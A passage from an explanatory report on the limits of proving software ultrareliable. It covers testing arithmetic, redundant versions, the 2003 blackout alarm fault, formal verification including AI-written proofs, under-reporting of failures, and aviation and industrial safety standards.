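2. If the line continues, the program reaches this level after 23 repairs.
3. Before anyone can make the 23rd repair, someone has to find the 23rd fault, which by then causes a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, this takes about 340,000 years on average.

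For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. This is less than the 1.14 million years of life testing, but still too long to be practical. The estimates also depend on a trend seen over six repairs holding for another 17.

Littlewood explains why debugging has diminishing returns. Faults that often cause failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. In one command and control system, as total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds.

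### Redundant versions

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates with spare parts. They run three computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies and use the majority output, so the system survives if one breaks. Three copies of one program would all contain the same faults, so software engineers adapted the idea into *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority output.

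Suppose each of three versions fails on one run in a million. If they fail independently, a given pair fails on the same run with probability 10⁻¹². There are three possible pairs, so the system fails on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of runs, or about 10⁻⁸ times per hour at one run a second. With independence, engineers could test each version to a practical level and calculate the system's failure rate by multiplication. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

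John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them. If the versions had failed independently at that rate, two or more should have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed this result.

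Littlewood attributes the result to programmers' tendency to make similar mistakes and to some inputs being harder to handle than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams have shared nothing. In experiments, several versions are consistently more reliable than one, but nobody can tell how much more in a particular case without measuring how often the versions fail together.

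Butler and Finelli point out that this measurement takes as long as the original test. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as evidence that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

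Students wrote the versions in the experiment, and those versions failed far more often than any flight software would. Butler and Finelli agree that the result applies to ultrareliable software only by extrapolation. But a similar experiment on much better versions would take centuries to produce any joint failures, so it could not establish independence either. They concluded that engineers must either set requirements low enough to test or give up measuring whether software meets them. Littlewood adds that these limits apply to what anyone can show before a system enters service. Some aircraft have since built up service records that support the claims made for them beforehand.

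### Faults that only a large user base meets

In Adams's 1984 figures for IBM software that had already passed IBM's tests, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years, or 44 million hours. A program with only one such fault would count as ultrareliable. In the nine products that Littlewood tabulates, another 27% to 29% of the faults would each appear about once in 1,600 years.

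Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, inferred from Adams's study that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of all failures. This seems to confuse a share of the faults with a share of the failures. For the first product in Littlewood's table, multiplying each class's share of the faults by how often such a fault causes a failure shows that the rarest third of the faults would cause less than 1% of the failures, and the most common 2% would cause about two-thirds. A vendor who repairs the common faults therefore makes the product much more reliable while leaving most of its faults in place. This is good enough for an office computer, but in a machine that can kill someone, the remaining 1% of failures may include a fatal one.

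Suppose a fault causes a failure once in every 5,000 years of running on one machine, on average. A tester who runs ten machines for a year has about a 0.2% chance of seeing it. If the program contains 100 such faults, the tester has an 18% chance of seeing any of them. But 10,000 customers running the same program would have about 200 failures a year from these faults. Each customer would see one about every 50 years and would probably take it for a fluke. Customers also use a program in ways its testers did not think of, which can make a fault cause failures much more often at some sites than average.

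#### The alarm software in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Almost two hours earlier, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working. As power lines failed, some after touching trees, the operators received no alarms and did not realise how serious the situation was.

The software was part of a control system called XA/21, made by GE Energy. Kevin Poulsen, who investigated the fault for the website SecurityFocus in 2004, reported that it was a race condition, like the one behind Malfunction 54 on the Therac-25. Two processes accessed the same data at the same moment and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This error was possible for only milliseconds at a time. GE's engineers reproduced the failure by inserting delays into the program while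 feeding it alarms.

Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, told Poulsen that the company had tested its software exhaustively and had more than three million hours of operation in which nothing had set off the fault. Three million hours is about 342 years, so the figure must combine many installations. A hundred control rooms would reach it in about three and a half years. If the vendor's count is accurate, it supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one per million hours. At a rate just under that bound, a hundred control rooms would still have almost one failure a year on average.

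Not all of those hours could have revealed the fault, because it could cause a failure only when two processes accessed the same data within milliseconds of each other. Unum did not say how often that had happened. GE also could not know that nothing had ever triggered the fault. If an operator had restarted a frozen alarm program without telling anyone, GE would still have counted those hours as free of failures.

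### Testing every input

An exhaustive test, taken literally, tries every possible input. GE's testing cannot have been exhaustive in this sense. A few tests of a physical object can support conclusions about many conditions, because similar conditions usually give similar results. For example, a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 39. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), software lacks this continuity, so a limited number of tests seldom gives compelling evidence about all conditions. Engineers who rely on testing alone have to try every case to support a claim that a failure cannot occur.

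A device that reads one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and testing them all takes 72 minutes at a million tests a second. If the device reads two such numbers, testing every combination at that rate takes 585,000 years. RISC-V International, the organisation behind an open processor design, gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits. At a billion tests a second, trying every possible input would take over 40 trillion years.

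Stored data count as inputs too. The second Therac-25 fault made the software skip its check of the turntable whenever a one-byte counter was zero. Testing the set-up routine with all 256 counter values and each turntable position would have exposed the fault in fewer than a thousand runs, but a tester would first have had to realise that the counter mattered. To find the fault behind Malfunction 54, a tester would also have had to vary the timing of the keystrokes.

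Exhaustive testing therefore suits small devices with few inputs, little memory and simple timing, and some nuclear regulators accept it for these. If the list of cases is complete and the tester knows the right answer to each, passing every test is as good as a proof that no fault in the device's logic can make it give a wrong answer, though the hardware can still wear out or break.

### Reasoning about the code

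For larger programs, engineers can study the code itself. Even careful development usually leaves a few faults. The best result Ladkin knew of in 2005 was a smart-card project of 100,000 lines with 0.04 defects per thousand lines, or about four defects in total.

*Static analysis* examines a program without running it, for example to find places where it could divide by zero or read past the end of a list. Some tools miss some of these places. A *sound* tool flags all of them, along with many places where the fault cannot occur. If engineers show that every warning from a sound tool is a false alarm, they can claim that the program will never divide by zero, but not that its answers are right.

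Analysts used a tool called MALPAS on the roughly 100,000 lines of code in Sizewell B's main protection system. Littlewood calls this the largest exercise of its type ever attempted, but the tool could not handle some of the more complex code. The experts who weighed this analysis together with the test results and development records would not support the failure probability first required, 1 in 10,000 demands, and agreed on 1 in 1,000 instead.

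*Formal verification* can cover much more of a program's behaviour than testing can. Someone writes a *specification*, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then proves that every possible run satisfies it. Such proofs often rely on an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. The invariant therefore holds for every input and for runs of any length, so nobody has to test each run.

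For example, to prove that the Therac-25's software always checked the turntable, an engineer would need the invariant that the counter is never zero after the program adds one to it. This holds for every starting value except 255, from which the counter returns to zero. The proof would fail at that step, and the engineer would find the fault without running the machine. But if the engineer had treated the counter as an ordinary whole number, which can grow forever, the proof would have been valid but would not have revealed the fault, because its model of the counter left out the return to zero.

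Until recently, most projects did not use such proofs because they took too much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives figures for two well-known examples. CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine code, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof. The seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

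Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes its input to a library. Claude turned the expected outcome of these tests into mathematical statements and tried to prove them for all inputs up to a certain size. A separate program, Rocq, checked every proof.

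EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that no input under 64 MB can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check in any of 239 fuzz-test programs. Exhaustive testing could not establish this, because an input of nearly 64 MB has about 500 million bits and trying every input is already infeasible at 100 bits. The project took a few weeks.

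Claude also found faults, and in some cases repaired the code before proving it. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Украина, describes one in an image decoder that could be triggered only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Ordinary tests had missed such faults for years. For these test programs, Anthropic and Theorem can now say that a crash cannot happen, whatever the input, provided the conditions stated in the theorem hold. No number of clean fuzzing runs would have justified that claim.

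#### What the specification leaves out

The theorem says that the test program ends normally. An image decoder that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy it.

Writing down everything else that a program should do is difficult, and a later experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much this matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four projects with 21 known logic bugs, which are bugs that break a rule the program should follow. The model found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out the rules itself and argue informally that the code obeyed them, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rules. Fuzzing with the model's help found none without the rules and one with them.

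Sometimes the requirements themselves are wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software met its requirements, so a proof against them could have succeeded. According to the National Research Council, failures come far more often from mistaken assumptions about how and where people will use a system than from simple coding errors. Its example is the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was dependable until engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

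#### The input bound, the compiler and the hardware

The theorem does not cover a fault that needs a 65 MB input, or a fault in any part of a library that the test programs do not call.

The proofs concern compiled machine code rather than the source code that programmers write. A *compiler* translates source code into machine code, and a proof about the source code is of little use if the compiler makes a mistake. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as one reason for working on the machine code directly. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers found a previously unknown bug in the compiler for Rust, a widely used programming language.

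But a proof about machine code covers only that machine code. Anthropic and Theorem proved their results for RISC-V processors, whereas most desktop computers use x86 and most phones use Arm. Compiling the same library for either of those produces different machine code, which the proof does not cover.

The proofs also assume that the processor and the Linux operating system behave like their mathematical models. Ladkin mentions that an alpha particle might change one bit of a program in memory. If that happened to one of these programs, it could crash even though the theorem would still be true.

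They also cover only programs that run one task at a time. The failures behind Malfunction 54 and FirstEnergy's silent alarms could occur only when two tasks were running at once. A proof for a program with concurrent tasks has to cover every order in which the tasks can access their shared data.

#### Who checks the assumptions

When a machine checks a proof, human reviewers can focus on the statement it proves instead of the proof itself. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a program called Lean checked. The proof depends on about 26,000 other lines that Lean cannot confirm are correct, because they define what "secure" means and how the processor works. A mistake in those lines could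 make the whole proof irrelevant. However, the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging rather than the full Signal library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

People have found gaps of this kind after verification. In 2025, two companies announced a project to verify the core parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton, writing on an Ethereum Foundation website, says the work established strong security properties for certain parts, but describes gaps that were found later, in addition to the limitations already known.

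### Combining a proof with a failure rate

Littlewood suggests a way to use a proof that might be wrong. He considers a nuclear plant with a complex main protection system and a much simpler backup. Engineers can test the main system but have no hope of proving it perfect. They may be able to prove the backup perfect, though they should allow for a mistake in the proof or its assumptions.

Littlewood then makes a pessimistic assumption: if the backup has any fault at all, it fails every time the main system does. The plant is unprotected only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. If these two things are independent, then:

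P(both fail) = P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

If a main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that its backup is imperfect, both fail together on 1 demand in a million. Showing with 99% confidence that the main system meets its 1 in 10,000 rate takes about 46,000 test demands without a failure. Showing the one-in-a-million rate by testing both systems together would take 4.6 million.

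Independence is easier to defend here than for the 27 student programs, which could all fail on the same difficult input. Whether the backup is perfect does not change from one demand to the next, so a difficult input cannot make perfection less likely.

The weak point is the figure of 1 in 100, because nobody has counted how often proofs like this have a flaw that matters. Testing cannot settle that figure either. Butler and Finelli note that no experiment can show whether formal verification or redundancy works better for ultrareliable systems, so engineers must choose between them on other grounds. If the engineers in Littlewood's example could defend only a 90% chance that the backup is perfect, they could claim one failure in 100,000 demands, ten times the rate they could claim with the 1 in 100 figure. To claim that the plant's protection can never fail, they would need to be certain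 that the proof and all its assumptions are right.

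## Would the failure have been noticed and recorded?

The formulas for a clean record assume that somebody noticed and recorded every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood want any safety argument based on operating history to include documents showing that this assumption holds, but few organisations could produce them. Most can at best estimate how many failures they would have missed.

### From event to record

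A failure gets into the record only if five steps succeed: it has an effect that someone can see, someone attributes the effect to the software, someone reports it, the report reaches the people who will make the claim, and someone keeps the report. The search sensitivity, s, is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. It is 59% if each chance is 90%, and 33% if each is 80%.

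Some failures have no visible effect. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators saw no new alarms, just as they would have on a quiet day. Testers have the same difficulty. They rely on an *oracle*, which is anything that decides whether a test run succeeded. Strigini and Littlewood use the term *oracle coverage* for the probability that the oracle detects a failure when one occurs. In fuzzing, the oracle is usually a crash, but a program can write to the wrong part of its memory without crashing. Testers can raise the coverage by adding a tool that turns such errors into crashes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists an oracle that misses true failures among the possible reasons for an unbroken run of successes. Assessors need additional evidence to rule such reasons out.

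People who see the effect of a software failure may blame something else. *Medical Devices* (Chelimsky, 1987) reports on a survey of American hospitals by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. The GAO asked staff about problems in 1984 with ten kinds of device, including infusion pumps and heart-rhythm alarms. Staff attributed about a third of the problems wholly or mainly to wear, and they were least likely to report these outside the hospital. The manufacturer would therefore have been unlikely to hear of a software failure that staff mistook for a worn part.

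Investigators usually need the device to correct such a mistake. *Real-World Experience With the Angio-Seal Closure Device*, a review of FDA reports on a device that seals punctured arteries, notes that users returned only a minority of the devices to the manufacturer. It also warns that a manufacturer investigating its own product may be biased. After a software failure, users may have nothing to return, because the machine works again once someone restarts it.

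#### Whether anyone reports it

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has measured how much patient harm hospitals fail to record. Auditors took 266 cases of known harm to Medicare patients, from devices or any other cause, and asked the hospitals whether their systems had captured them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and that the auditors could not tell about the rest. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. An earlier audit, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, looked only at incident reporting systems and found that they had captured 14% of harm events.

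Even failures that cause severe harm can go unrecorded. In the later HHS OIG audit, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. In the GAO survey, staff were less likely to report a problem to an outside body if it had injured a patient, and one of the unreported problems involved a death. More than half of the staff did not know that they could report problems to the FDA. According to Insurance Journal's *FDA Cites Hospitals for Under-Reporting of Injuries from Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA inspected 17 hospitals after two device scandals and found many events that they should have reported but had not.

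Familiar problems can go unreported too. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* compares two kinds of implanted defibrillator, one with leads running through the veins and a newer one that sits under the skin. In trials and large registries, the two give unnecessary shocks at comparable rates. But the rate calculated from reports to the FDA is 3.5% for the newer devices and 0.2% for the older ones. One likely reason is that doctors are more inclined to report a problem when they are unsure how to manage it. A search that relies on users' reports may therefore miss failures that users have got used to, like the blown fuses on Chicago's Therac-20.

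#### Whether the report arrives and survives

In the GAO survey, hospitals had reported only 593 of 1,175 problems to anyone outside the hospital. Manufacturers had 12% of the problems in their central files, and the FDA had records of less than 1%. Of the reports sent to manufacturers, 54% went only to regional offices, which may not have forwarded them. A manufacturer that searched its central files in good faith would have missed about seven in eight problems. AECL's staff may have been in a similar position when they told Yakima there had been no other injuries.

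These figures are from 1984, and a federal rule requiring manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries took effect only that December. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that in any year since 1985, only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report had done so, though GAO could not tell how many were breaking the rule.

The FDA now receives more than a million device adverse event reports a year, but many arrive late. *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study in The BMJ of 4.4 million reports filed between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of them after the 30-day limit, and more than two-thirds of the late ones over six months after learning of the event. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) states that nearly 30% of the reports were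 late or had missing or invalid dates. Because of these delays, a search of the database today will miss some of last winter's failures.

The number of reports also depends on whether anyone asks for them. The FDA set up the MedSun network to overcome under-reporting, and GAO gives an average of about 7.5 reports a year from each hospital in it, compared with 0.045 per hospital before. The hospitals that joined may have been unusually diligent, but that is unlikely to explain a 167-fold difference. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial in which researchers argue for this sort of active surveillance, using data from routine care.

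Finally, somebody has to keep the report. Hospitals in the GAO survey made 83% of their outside reports orally, so any lasting record depended on someone taking notes. Electronic logs are better evidence while they last, but many machines have limited log storage and overwrite the oldest entries. If a machine keeps 90 days of logs and a complaint arrives after six months, the machine has already overwritten the entries that could have shown whether the failure occurred.

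The reason for a gap in the logs matters as much as its size. If an unrelated disk fault destroyed a fifth of the logs, the rest cover a fifth less exposure. But if the failure itself stops the logging program, the surviving logs will contain no failures, however many there were.

#### Multiplying the steps

Epidemiologists have estimated the probability of each step in a chain of this kind. Poliovirus paralyses only a few of the people it infects, so countries look for it by testing children who develop sudden limp paralysis. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, estimated how well this worked in Australia. In the state of Victoria, they estimated that about 1% of infected children aged 5 to 14 would develop paralysis. Doctors notified about 65% of the expected cases of paralysis, about 30% of the notified cases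 had adequate samples, and the laboratory test detects the virus 97% of the time. Multiplying these rates shows that surveillance would detect about 1 infected child in 500.

If one Australian in 100,000 were infected, or about 199 people, the national system had an 8.2% chance of detecting the virus in a given month. If one in a million were infected, the chance was 0.9%. Watkins and colleagues began with a 50% probability that Australia was free of the virus. Five years without a detected case raised this to 96.9% assuming the higher level of infection, but only to 56.5% assuming the lower one.

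### How missed failures change the arithmetic

Suppose that each demand fails with probability p, and that a failure gets into the record with probability s, independently of any others. A demand then produces a recorded failure with probability ps, and the chance that n demands produce none is (1 − ps)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives ps ≈ 3/n when n is large, so the 95% bound on the failure probability is about:

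p ≤ 3/(ns)

Halving the sensitivity doubles the bound, so it takes twice the exposure to reach the original bound. *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, 1992) found that imperfect detection does not necessarily stop testers from establishing very low failure probabilities.

A claim that no failure has happened depends on s in another way. If N failures did happen, the chance that all of them escaped the record is:

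(1 − s)^N

If each failure independently has a 50% chance of going unrecorded, four failures will all go unrecorded about 6% of the time. That chance is the same whether the record covers a thousand hours of operation or a billion, because it depends only on the number of failures and the chance of missing each one.

GE Energy's record for the alarm software in the 2003 blackout was about three million hours without a known failure. What it proves depends on how likely GE was to hear of one:

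| Search sensitivity | 95% bound on failures per million hours | Chance that a single failure went unrecorded | Fewest failures the record rules out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 5% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.12 | 8.3 | 88% | 24 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% | 299 |

The row for 0.12 uses the share of problems that GAO found in manufacturers' central files. GE's share may have been much higher, but Unum's statement doesn't show whether it was.

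If the failure rate were at its upper bound, the expected number of failures over the whole record would be the bound multiplied by the exposure, which is 3/s. This number does not depend on the length of the record, because the bound falls in proportion as the exposure grows. At s = 0.5, it is six failures.

Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian calculation leads to the same conclusion. An observer who starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible puts the probability of surviving a future period at the failure-free hours so far divided by the sum of those hours and the future hours. If no failure is recorded in t hours watched with sensitivity s, those hours count as st failure-free hours, and an unrecorded failure is as likely as a failure in a further (1 − s)t hours. The probability that no failure occurred is therefore st / (st + (1 − s)t), which equals s however long the software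 was watched. A longer record does help an observer who thinks the software may be fault-free, because it makes a fault less likely. But that observer needs other evidence for the initial belief, so exposure alone does not establish that no failure occurred.

More exposure cannot remove doubt about whether the log can record the failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the logging program cannot record this kind of failure. Even if the failure happened every day, the log would have at least a 10% chance of showing none, so no amount of exposure can support more than 90% confidence. Ammann and colleagues found a similar limit in testing. Assessors may never reach the confidence they want unless they make very strong assumptions about how failures are detected, and Ammann and colleagues thought those assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice.

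### Measuring the sensitivity of a search

#### Planting known cases

One way to test a search is to plant cases in the records, such as invented complaints or altered log files, and count how many the searchers find. If they find all of 59 planted cases, they can claim a sensitivity of at least 0.95 with 95% confidence, because a search with a sensitivity of exactly 0.95 would find all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). The formula is the same as for a clean record, with missed cases in place of failures. A test that allows one miss needs 93 planted cases to support the same claim. To claim a sensitivity of at least 0.99 with the same confidence, the searchers must find all of 299 planted cases.

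*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies this kind of test to programs that sort items into two groups. It warns that choosing a program's settings after seeing the results can make the program look more reliable than it is. Searchers who keep adding keywords until they have found all 59 planted cases should therefore test the final keywords on a newly planted set before they claim that the search is reliable.

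A more serious problem is that planted cases may be easier to find than real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 target programs containing planted faults, using more than 80 years of processor time. In one version of tcpdump, a program that analyses network traffic, the fuzzers found 59 of the 76 planted faults but none of the 28 known real ones. Across all the targets, the fuzzers found none of 50 real faults. If each real fault had the same chance of being found, that chance was below 6% at 95% confidence.

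Bundt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from where the faults were. The main planting tool runs a program on a sample input and puts faults along the path the program takes. Fuzzers spend much of their time near that path, and the real faults were further from it.

A search of written records could mislead in the same way. Someone inventing a complaint about a radiation overdose will probably use the word "overdose", but Yakima's staff had seen a striped reddening of the skin. It helps if whoever writes the planted cases does not know the search terms, or adapts the cases from real reports of similar failures.

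#### Comparing two searches

*Capture-recapture* estimates how many cases two independent searches have both missed. Let a be the number of cases that both searches find, b the number that only the first finds, and c the number that only the second finds. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which compares official and church records of deaths, gives the number missing from both as:

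x = bc/a

The method uses each search to test the other. Suppose a manufacturer looks for minor dosing errors and finds 30 in its complaints and 20 in its service logs, including 12 that appear in both. Then a = 12, b = 18 and c = 8. The complaints contain 12 of the 20 errors in the logs, so their sensitivity is about 60%. The logs contain 12 of the 30 errors in the complaints, so their sensitivity is about 40%. The formula gives an estimate of 18 × 8 / 12 = 12 errors that both searches missed. Together the searches found 38 of an estimated 50 errors, so their combined sensitivity is about 76%.

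If neither search finds anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero. A manufacturer who says that a serious overdose has never happened must therefore measure sensitivity on events that have happened, such as minor dosing errors, and argue that the figure also applies to serious overdoses. Even if it does, there would be a 24% chance that both searches missed a single serious overdose.

The estimate is also too optimistic if both searches tend to find the same cases. Suppose that 100 failures occurred, 50 of them conspicuous, and that each search finds 80% of the conspicuous ones and none of the others. Both searches will find about 32 of the same cases, and each will find about eight that the other misses. The formula then gives only two missing cases and a combined sensitivity of 96%, when the true figure is 48%.

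The study *Legionnaires' disease* compared official notifications in Wallonia, Belgium, with a list from microbiologists. The law also required these microbiologists to notify cases, so the two lists were probably not independent, and reporting may have looked more complete than it was. In the Bohol study, the researchers found two official sources so closely linked that they merged them before making the comparison. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking whether two are independent requires a third.

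#### Checking against cases found elsewhere

An organisation can also take cases that came to light in other ways, such as lawsuits or accident inquiries, and check how many are in its own records. The HHS OIG audit did this with its 266 harm events and found that the hospitals had recorded between 35% and 51% of them, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. A GAO report on device recalls from 1983 to 1988, which LegiStorm summarises, did a similar check for the FDA and found that only 22% of the recalls had the required problem report on file.

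These are real cases, so they were not made artificially easy to find. But they exclude failures that nobody noticed anywhere, which are also the least likely to be in the organisation's own records. The measured sensitivity will therefore tend to be too high.

Polio surveillance has another check that works even when there are no cases of polio, because other diseases cause the same kind of paralysis. *Surveillance To Track Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* counts a country's surveillance as sensitive enough only if it finds at least two of these non-polio cases per 100,000 children under 15. A software vendor could likewise count reports of minor faults. If none have come from a country with hundreds of machines, the lack of serious reports from there is very weak evidence that no serious failure occurred.

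### What a search report must state

Another investigator should be able to repeat a search from the report and get the same result. For that, the report has to contain:

- The definition of the event. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, hospitals often missed harm because they defined it narrowly. "An overdose caused by software" is a poor definition for a search, because the people who write the first report seldom know the cause. "Any dose more than 10% above the prescription, or any unexplained injury in the treated area" is better.
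- The records that the searchers covered, with their dates, sites, software versions and total exposure, and the records that were missing, with the reason. The date of the search belongs here too, because some reports arrive months late.
- The method, including search terms and the rule for doubtful cases. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a keyword search of FDA reports on heart catheters, is unusually frank about its method. Nobody had checked its results against cases that people had sorted by hand, and it could not recognise negation, so a report that a patient had *not* had a stroke might count as a stroke.
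- The sensitivity of the search, how the searchers measured it, and on which cases. Without this figure, a search that finds nothing supports only a claim that there is no report.
- Who searched, who employed them, and whether anyone else decided which records they could see.

A manufacturer that had done all this might write that two outside engineers searched complaints and service logs covering 40,000 machine-years. They found no overdose as defined, but did find all 59 cases that a third engineer had planted. If the planted cases were as hard to find as real ones, the overdose rate would probably be below about one in 12,700 machine-years, and the search would have had up to a 5% chance of missing a single overdose.

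## What evidence do safety regulators accept?

A clean record of 40,000 machine-years, like the one in the last example, is about 350 million hours if the machines run day and night. A maker of car parts might use such a record to skip some development work, and an aircraft maker might get partial credit for it. A maker of medical devices would still have to assume the software will fail.

### Aviation

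The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets its strictest target for *catastrophic* failure conditions, which kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. Under its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), such a condition must be *extremely improbable*, which means that nobody expects it to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type, and that its average probability is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The guidance also says that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

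The number comes from rough arithmetic. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally among them, which gives about one per billion flight hours for each condition.

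In a large fleet, a failure condition can meet the numerical threshold for "extremely improbable" and still be expected to occur. If 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 900 million hours in total, so a condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would be expected about once. The FAA may also accept a calculated figure up to three times as high. It treats these numbers as guidelines and generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a condition is extremely improbable.

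#### Why software has no failure probability

Hardware engineers reach such low figures by multiplication. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden failure is present with probability 1 in 1,000 and a second failure occurs once in a million hours, so the combination occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Unlike other components, software has no failure rate in this calculation. DO-178C, the 2011 successor to the 1992 aviation software standard, sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could cause. Level A, for catastrophic conditions, has 71 objectives, and level D has 26. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". A developer who meets every level A objective can claim to have followed the required process, but not to have shown a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The standard gives no guidance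 on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which developers find defects, because its writers had no confidence in the results.

The FAA uses *error* for a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which this report calls a fault. It accepts exhaustive testing as a way to find errors in simple systems. For complex ones it accepts *development assurance*, a planned set of reviews, tests and other checks that become more rigorous as the possible harm increases. Software errors are given no probability, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate one for crew or maintenance errors either. AECL's 1983 analysis of the Therac-25 also left programming errors out of its probabilities, but AECL did not have to produce separate evidence about them of the kind development assurance provides.

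#### What service history must show

An applicant can use service experience from other aircraft to show that equipment works properly, if the applicant can show that this experience is valid for the new installation. DO-178C also allows some credit for *service history*, the past operation of a product offered as evidence of its safety. The applicant has to show that:

- the operating conditions were relevant to the new use;
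- the developer kept track of versions and changes;
- users reported problems reliably, and someone analysed them;
- the length of service and the number of errors found are good enough for the software's level.

No fixed number of hours guarantees approval. The 350-million-hour record would be weak evidence if it came from office computers, or if nobody knew which version each machine had been running.

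#### The dispute over flight controls

The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant shows they are independent. Independence is difficult to show for redundant computers that all run the same program.

According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has said it will not accept development assurance as the only protection against a common fault that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls. The agency set out this position in a 2014 draft it never formally issued. The FAA disagreed about the use of separately written programs, and in 2022 the two agencies were still trying to align their rules.

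Daniels and Tudor argue that the research behind EASA's position does not support it. Separate teams make some of the same mistakes, and writing a program twice cannot correct a mistake in the requirements both teams received. This is a good argument against assuming that two programs fail independently. It is a weaker argument against having any backup, because EASA has said it does not require separately written software, and the backup could be a simpler system.

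### Industrial systems

The general standard for safety electronics in industry, IEC 61508, gives each safety function a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. A safety function might close a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Annex D of the standard's seventh part gives the failure-free record that a manufacturer needs in order to claim each level for software that already exists:

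| Level | Allowed probability of failure per demand | Failure-free demands at 99% (95%) confidence | Allowed dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours at 99% (95%) confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 460 (300) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 million (3 million) |
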